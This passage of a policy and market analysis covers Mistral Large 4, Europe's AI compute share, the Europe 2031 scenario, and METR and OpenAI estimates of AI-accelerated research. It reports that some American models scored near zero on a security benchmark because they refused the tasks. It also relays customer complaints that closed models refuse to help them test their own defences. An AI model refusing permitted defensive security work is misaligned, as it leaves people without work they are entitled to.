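Large 4 had not caught up with Kimi K3 almost three months after Moonshot announced it. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Adding the 2.7 months between the two releases gives Large 4 a minimum lag of about four months on the Artificial Analysis index and seven on the ECI.

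Three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41% by the time Mistral published the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The published version scored just above GLM-5.3 and almost twice as high as K3, but GPT-6 Astra scored about 60%. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, expects further gains as the company's training capacity grows, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*.

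Mistral claims that the preview of Large 4 scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair flaws in real programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they refused tasks on safety grounds. Both American models beat Large 4 on the other two tests in the same security index.

### How independence becomes revenue

Customers who need to test their own defences can't use a model that refuses to help, however capable it is. Lample says customers have complained that closed models do this, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. His colleague Pierre Stock adds that nobody can easily cut off access to a model whose weights people have copied across the internet.

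Besides its models, Mistral sells hosting, custom training and products built on them to more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, and it works with several European governments. Europe accounted for about 60% of its revenue in February. Its August plan included hosting Chinese open models, according to ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). This would let Mistral earn money from customers who prefer another developer's model but want it on European machines.

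These customers must value independence highly, because GPT-6 Luna matches the Large 4 preview on the Artificial Analysis index for about a sixteenth of the cost per task. Large 4 is expensive partly because it produced 200 million tokens in the tests, compared with a median of 81 million.

Mistral has also begun raising money from this demand before it builds the capacity. In August it started selling "European Compute Units", which commit a customer to buying computing capacity for around five years with no early exit. Mistral can show lenders these commitments when it borrows to build. The first five buyers were the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, points out that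 ASML is also a major investor in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of open-market demand than one from an unrelated company would be.

In July Microsoft, one of Mistral's biggest customers for compute, agreed to a multi-billion-dollar deal to use some of Mistral's chips in Europe. The contract helps Mistral finance data centres, but Mistral won't be able to use those chips for its own research. The chips will come from Nvidia, so Mistral will still depend on an American supplier.

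There is no clear sign that the June 2026 export order raised Mistral's revenue, and the twentyfold growth came before it. Mistral had more than 100 large customers in February and more than 125 in September, which is steady growth rather than a surge. Johan Bergqvist, the chief financial officer, cited the politics of access to AI as a reason for Europe to have its own supplier, but worries about American foreign policy were already bringing Mistral customers in February. Mistral also set its $1 billion target that month, so merely reaching it would not show that the order helped.

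A longer ban could matter a great deal to Mistral but little to the leaders. If American developers lost $22 billion of foreign revenue, half of what OpenAI and Anthropic probably earn abroad, and a tenth of that work moved to Mistral at the same price, Mistral would gain $2.2 billion a year. That is more than twice its year-end target, but Anthropic added as much to its run rate in about a week in October.

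### The Europe 2031 scenario

Some Europeans think it is already too late to catch up. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published in June 2026, follows a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously. In the story, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, and the United States and China ban open frontier models. In 2029 the US government rations AI by country and halves the compute that most of Europe gets from American cloud companies. By 2031 it is demanding control of ASML, the only company the entire AI industry depends on that is still European-owned.

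Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies the story, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% today. Data centres that companies and governments have already announced would raise it to 8% in 2028, before faster building elsewhere brings it back to just under 5% in 2031. Europe's capacity would grow more than sevenfold, from 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to over 17 in 2031. The world total would grow slightly faster, to 373 gigawatts, and the United States would have about 70% of it.

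These figures include all capacity located in Europe, regardless of who uses it. Mistral's 44 megawatts at Bruyères-le-Châtel are about 2% of Europe's capacity for 2026. Europe's 5% share therefore greatly overstates the capacity European developers can use for training.

The revenue–compute loop makes catching up harder the longer a developer waits. Chip factories are already running near their limit, so a late starter has to outbid companies that are growing faster. Data centres also take years to build. Even if Europe had decided in 2026 to aim for 15% of the world's compute by 2031, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031, according to the forecast. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the forecast, says Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition" in large language models (Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences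 of European inaction*).

*Europe 2031* therefore recommends that Europe seek leverage over the leaders rather than parity with them. Europe would build tens of gigawatts of data centres with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to their models. It would also form a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and focus its own development on robotics and industrial AI.

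### The critics

Frederike, a policy writer with a Substack newsletter, has published a reply that mostly attacks the remedy. A 15% share in 2031 would be about 55 gigawatts. Running all year, that would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Most of that capacity would run American models for European customers, so Europe would take on the cost and still depend on American companies.

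The promised guarantees look weak even within the story. When compute becomes scarce in 2029, Washington cuts Europe's allocation because it needs the capacity itself. Frederike argues that a guarantee is worthless if Washington honours it only when doing so requires no sacrifice. Juijn answers that a European government could, in the worst case, cut the power to American data centres on its soil. This threat would give Europe some bargaining power, but carrying it out would also cut off the Europeans who use those data centres.

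Frederike also doubts that the frontier will stay as valuable as the scenario requires. If several companies offer similar models, or open-weight models become good enough for most work, prices could fall towards the cost of computing. Anthropic's high margins in the first half of 2026 are evidence against this so far, though its later price cuts are weak evidence for it.

Europe could train smaller models, adapt open-weight ones, or do both, instead of making an expensive attempt to reach the frontier. Frederike thinks the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are large public-private computing centres, have far too few resources for frontier training. Adapting open-weight models is cheap and leaves Europe in control of the result, but it also keeps Europe behind the frontier. Frederike cites an average gap of three to four months, while in private tests open-weight models trail by eight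 to ten months.

Another critic, Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, calls public spending on data centres with American partners misguided and would rather build on Europe's strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models, according to *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute objects to copying the American approach because of its consequences for safety.

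The June order came within two days of the scenario's release. In the scenario, the United States does not restrict Europe's access to frontier models until three years after that date. The order made the fear of losing access more credible. Neither Juijn nor Frederike expects Europe to match the leading language models, and they disagree mainly about how much Europe should pay for access to them.

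### Public efforts and borrowed models

The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It estimates that this will cost €200 billion by 2036, with most of the money coming from private companies. Juijn compares this with one quarter's spending by the big American cloud companies. That is a slight exaggeration, since American data-centre investment, at roughly $800 billion a year, takes about three and a half months to reach the same amount. The proposal could also help European developers find customers, because it would set stricter requirements for independence from foreign suppliers for more sensitive public work.

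Governments are also investing directly in Mistral. The French public investment bank Bpifrance and Luxembourg joined the September round alongside Samsung, ASML and American venture capital firms. This concentrates Europe's money in one company but leaves Europe with only one serious candidate to catch up with US developers.

Other countries have announced larger data centres than Mistral has. These are the gigawatt-scale plans in the *Europe 2031* forecast:

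| Country | Announced sites | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| India | 3, 1 and 1 GW | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 3 and 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Canada | 2.4 and 1.2 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.5, 1 and 1 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 1.5 and 1 GW | 2.5 GW |

Together they come to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the forecast for all of Europe in 2031. Britain could have a site of more than 500 megawatts by then, and Japan has plans for several hundred megawatts. Companies may never finish some of these projects, or may rent the chips at finished sites to American developers. Members of the proposed coalition of Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries would also be competing for the same chips.

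A country can have a national model much sooner by adapting another developer's model. Singapore and developers in the United Arab Emirates did this with Alibaba's Qwen, which saved them the most expensive stage of training. Such a model can be excellent in a local language or for government work, but its general ability usually starts at the level of the Chinese original. Its lag behind the frontier is therefore roughly the original's lag plus the time spent adapting it. These countries also depend on Alibaba continuing to publish good weights.

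### Could a US developer move abroad?

If Anthropic or OpenAI moved to Europe with its chips, staff and models, Europe would immediately have a developer on par with those in the United States. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, concludes that the US president could easily stop such a move with existing powers and probably would.

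The first obstacle is the Export Administration Regulations, the rules behind chip controls. Moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner doesn't change, and the president can change which items need a licence. The second is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the government can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. That could stop a company from transferring money and model weights even if it left its chips behind. The government can use either law without a new vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.

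A secret move would be practically impossible. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. Any American cloud company, bank or shipping firm that helped would be breaking the law too.

Anthropic could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but the US government could threaten to cut off chipmakers' access to American equipment and software if they supplied it. International banks that do business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer, and it would still owe payments on its existing compute contracts.

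A gradual move would be harder to recognise, since American developers already have reasons to use data centres abroad. Redwood Research expects a political backlash against a gradual move too, but says it has no good estimates of where each developer's compute is. The government issued the June order over a much smaller concern than losing a company, which supports Redwood's view of how far the government would go.

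These powers would do less to stop individual researchers from leaving. Redwood Research doubts that departing researchers would remember enough to build a competitive company from nothing. But they could join Mistral, which already has chips and can legally buy more.

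## AI-assisted research and forecasts of the gap

Developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research, so a company with better models may also improve them faster. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that this could widen the capability gap between leaders and followers even if the compute gap stayed the same. By November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the lag of public Chinese models had not grown, probably because Chinese developers had sped up too.

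### How faster research widens a gap

The feedback loop that You and Bye describe depends on customers. AI research agents add a shorter loop, because a developer can use a new model to help build its successor without selling the model to anyone.

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and better methods normally triple each side's efficiency every year. The gap in effective compute stays tenfold. If AI agents double the leader's rate of progress on methods, its efficiency rises ninefold in a year while the follower's triples, and the gap grows to thirtyfold even though the ratio of chips hasn't changed.

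The lag in months reacts more slowly. In the next example, the follower starts five months behind, as Kimi K2.6 was in April 2026. Both developers have been gaining 14 ECI points a year, roughly the frontier's recent pace. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in ECI points | Lag | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
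|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 9.3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 12.8 | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 12 | 19.8 | 8.5 months | 17 months |

For the first five months the lag doesn't move, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. After that it grows by half a month every month:

lag = (months since the speed-up + 5) / 2

The lag would pass 12 months after 19 months. The gap in points grows from the start, so it gives an earlier warning.

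### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to the conclusions quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

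When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That figure matters more for catch-up, because a follower has to match the best model from any American company. At 1.4 times, the five-month lag in the example would grow to seven months over a year.

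METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because the estimates came from informal polls and one person's productivity doesn't carry over directly to a whole company (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

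A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes that jump to OpenAI's models alone and suspects that Anthropic made the same jump a year or so later. If so, Anthropic was following a known method, which would be encouraging for other followers. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models. Such an increase would be odd if Anthropic had made a single jump, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

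Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that publishing that information would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could copy at least some of the speed-up if they knew how it worked.

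Anthropic was about to sell shares when the assessment came out, so a finding of rapid progress suited it commercially. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

### OpenAI's research tasks and training losses

OpenAI publishes more detail about how its agents perform in daily work. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

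People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They developed some of those behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

In a staff survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months. If this rough estimate is right, a leader with agents gets as much done as it would with 1.4 times the compute and no agents. A tenfold compute advantage over a follower without agents would then be equivalent to about a fourteenfold advantage.

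Progress has sped up much less at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on the company's version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the frontier since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, though the two figures come from different versions of the index.

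The most striking acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 models on internal code excluded from their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

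OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation. gw (2026) similarly argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then used two years of accumulated human research at once. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account.

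Capability did not grow seven times as fast either. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist replied to OpenAI with his own company's loss data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his main comparisons. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

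Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, many of them far fewer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10^25, so the final training runs for most Claude models were less than about ten times as large. Anthropic therefore probably owes much of its lead to the research that came before those runs, which is the part of the work that agents speed up.

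### What followers get from the same tools

The worked example changes a great deal if the follower uses agents too. By the fifth month, its own models reach the level at which the leader sped up. If those models also double the follower's pace, the lag stays at five months, although the gap in points doubles. If the follower can use the leader's models for research as soon as they are public, say from the second month, the lag shrinks.

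| What happens to the follower | Gap after 12 months | Lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Its pace doesn't change | 19.8 points | 8.5 months |
| It works 1.4 times as fast from month 5 | 16.6 points | 7.1 months |
| Its pace doubles from month 5 | 11.7 points | 5 months |
| Its pace doubles from month 2 | 8.2 points | 3.5 months |

A shortage of chips makes the smaller speed-up of 1.4 times plausible for a follower. Agents can write an experiment's code in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. If w is the share of research time that agents cannot shorten, and they do the rest a times as fast, then:

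speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / a)

If a developer spends 45% of its time waiting for chips (w = 45%) and AI agents make the rest of its work 12 times faster (a = 12, the figure from Anthropic's staff polls), its overall pace doubles. A follower with the same agents that spends 70% of its time waiting for chips speeds up only 1.4 times. OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

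The agents themselves are affordable. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. At that rate, agents for the 356 people who have written DeepSeek's main papers would cost about $310 million a year, or 4% of what DeepSeek raised in June. Chinese open-weight models would cost much less, and no American company can withdraw them.

Those models are weaker than the ones American researchers use, and the gap is larger than the public lag. Anthropic's researchers had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A follower has to wait for such a model to be released, and then for an open-weight model to match it or for someone to get around the restrictions on its use.

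Much less is public about AI-assisted research inside Chinese developers, and the main source, Anthropic, is a competitor. Anthropic claimed in May that Chinese developers were using American models to speed up their own research, and it later named Alibaba as one that had used Claude this way. Neither claim shows how much time the developers saved. Anthropic may find this use harder to detect than distillation, because it need not involve as many requests.

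The lag gives some indirect evidence about whether the frontier has sped up. If the frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025 and Chinese developers had kept theirs, a five-month lag would have grown to seven months by July 2026, and the gap to about 16 points. Even a speed-up of 1.4 times would have produced a gap of about 10 points. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that July, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months and about 4.5 points behind.

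Therefore, either Chinese developers have sped up too, or most of the American gains are in unreleased models. Both are probably true. Distillation and Moonshot's decision to train a much larger model could explain K3's progress even if research agents contributed nothing.

Diminishing returns could also help followers, because the leader would run into them first. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. With up to $10,000 per attempt, GPT-5.5 cut the time by about another 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while people had spent roughly $2,500 per 1%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. These models are older than the ones METR later studied at Anthropic, where it saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months. METR is not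 confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

OpenAI thinks AI could rapidly produce many pretraining advances as early as 2027, partly because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. Simple ideas are easy to copy once they leak, so followers might not fall as far behind as they would if the same progress came from bigger experiments.

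American developers might also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. OpenAI has since proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan suggests that developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. If only American companies accepted such limits, Chinese developers would catch up by a month's progress for every month the American companies paused.

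### What forecasters expected

Two of the best-known forecasts come from outside the AI companies. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* tracks a prediction from the 2025 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's annual report. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026 in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Main assumption | Interest in the outcome |
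|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI, 2025 | A Chinese developer tops a major leaderboard within a year | Chinese models keep gaining as they did in 2025 | Its author invests in AI companies |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Little narrowing for two to three years, more uncertainty later | China stays short of chips in the near term | Research group that sells no models |
| Anthropic, May 2026, first scenario | The US leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028 | Washington tightens chip controls and stops distillation | Competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for these policies |
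| Anthropic, May 2026, second scenario | China is a few months behind in 2028 | Chinese developers keep their access to American chips and models | As above |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027 | AI-assisted research keeps speeding up | Non-profit that warns about the risks of advanced AI |

State of AI's prediction does not seem to have come true. No Chinese model had taken and held first place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, when State of AI last updated its page. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, and the web design contest it won is too narrow to count. State of AI did better with another prediction, that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek R1 beat o1 on all three tests that State of AI cites, each by less than a percentage point.

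Epoch AI's forecast has held up so far when the gap is measured in months, though the gap in points narrowed more than the forecast would suggest. The forecast covers two to three years and has been tested for only eight months. November's US rule against renting chips to Chinese companies makes Epoch AI's assumption about chips more likely to hold.

Epoch AI was less accurate about AI-assisted research. In April it described the gains as noticeable at most and expected them to become much larger within a few years. Only seven months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, even its forecaster with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029.

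Chinese executives also worry that the gap will grow. Tang Jie of Z.ai said early in 2026 that "the gap is actually widening". The remark is more credible because Z.ai would attract more customers by claiming to have caught up, but pessimism can help a company that wants more chips, money or state support. On the ECI, however, the gap between the best Chinese and American models narrowed from April to July.

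Anthropic's two scenarios differ only in their policy assumptions. In the first, American models released in 2028 have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. The paper gives no estimate of how likely either scenario is.

Since May, events have moved towards the first scenario. The US government has restricted chip rentals, Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and Anthropic has introduced stronger defences against distillation. Even if the American pace stayed at twice the Chinese one from December 2026, a lead that started at five months would not reach 12 months until mid-2028, and would be about 15 months by the end of that year. A lead of 24 months would require American developers to speed up further or Chinese developers to slow down.

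The AI Futures Project and its critics disagree about how fast AI is progressing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. However, thezvi interprets METR's estimate as showing progress several months ahead of that scenario. METR's main measure depends on tasks that are easy to check, while OpenAI's is based on whatever its researchers choose to delegate.

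Naam's objection matters for catch-up because agents would have to get better at messy work to give a leader a lasting advantage. If they stay weak at it, people and chips will continue to determine how fast both sides progress, and forecasts like Epoch AI's will depend mostly on how many chips China can get. If the AI Futures Project is right, a leader could automate its research in 2027 while the best Chinese models were still a few months from doing the same. Even at five times today's pace, a five-month lag would then equal about 29 ECI points, or two years of progress at the recent rate.
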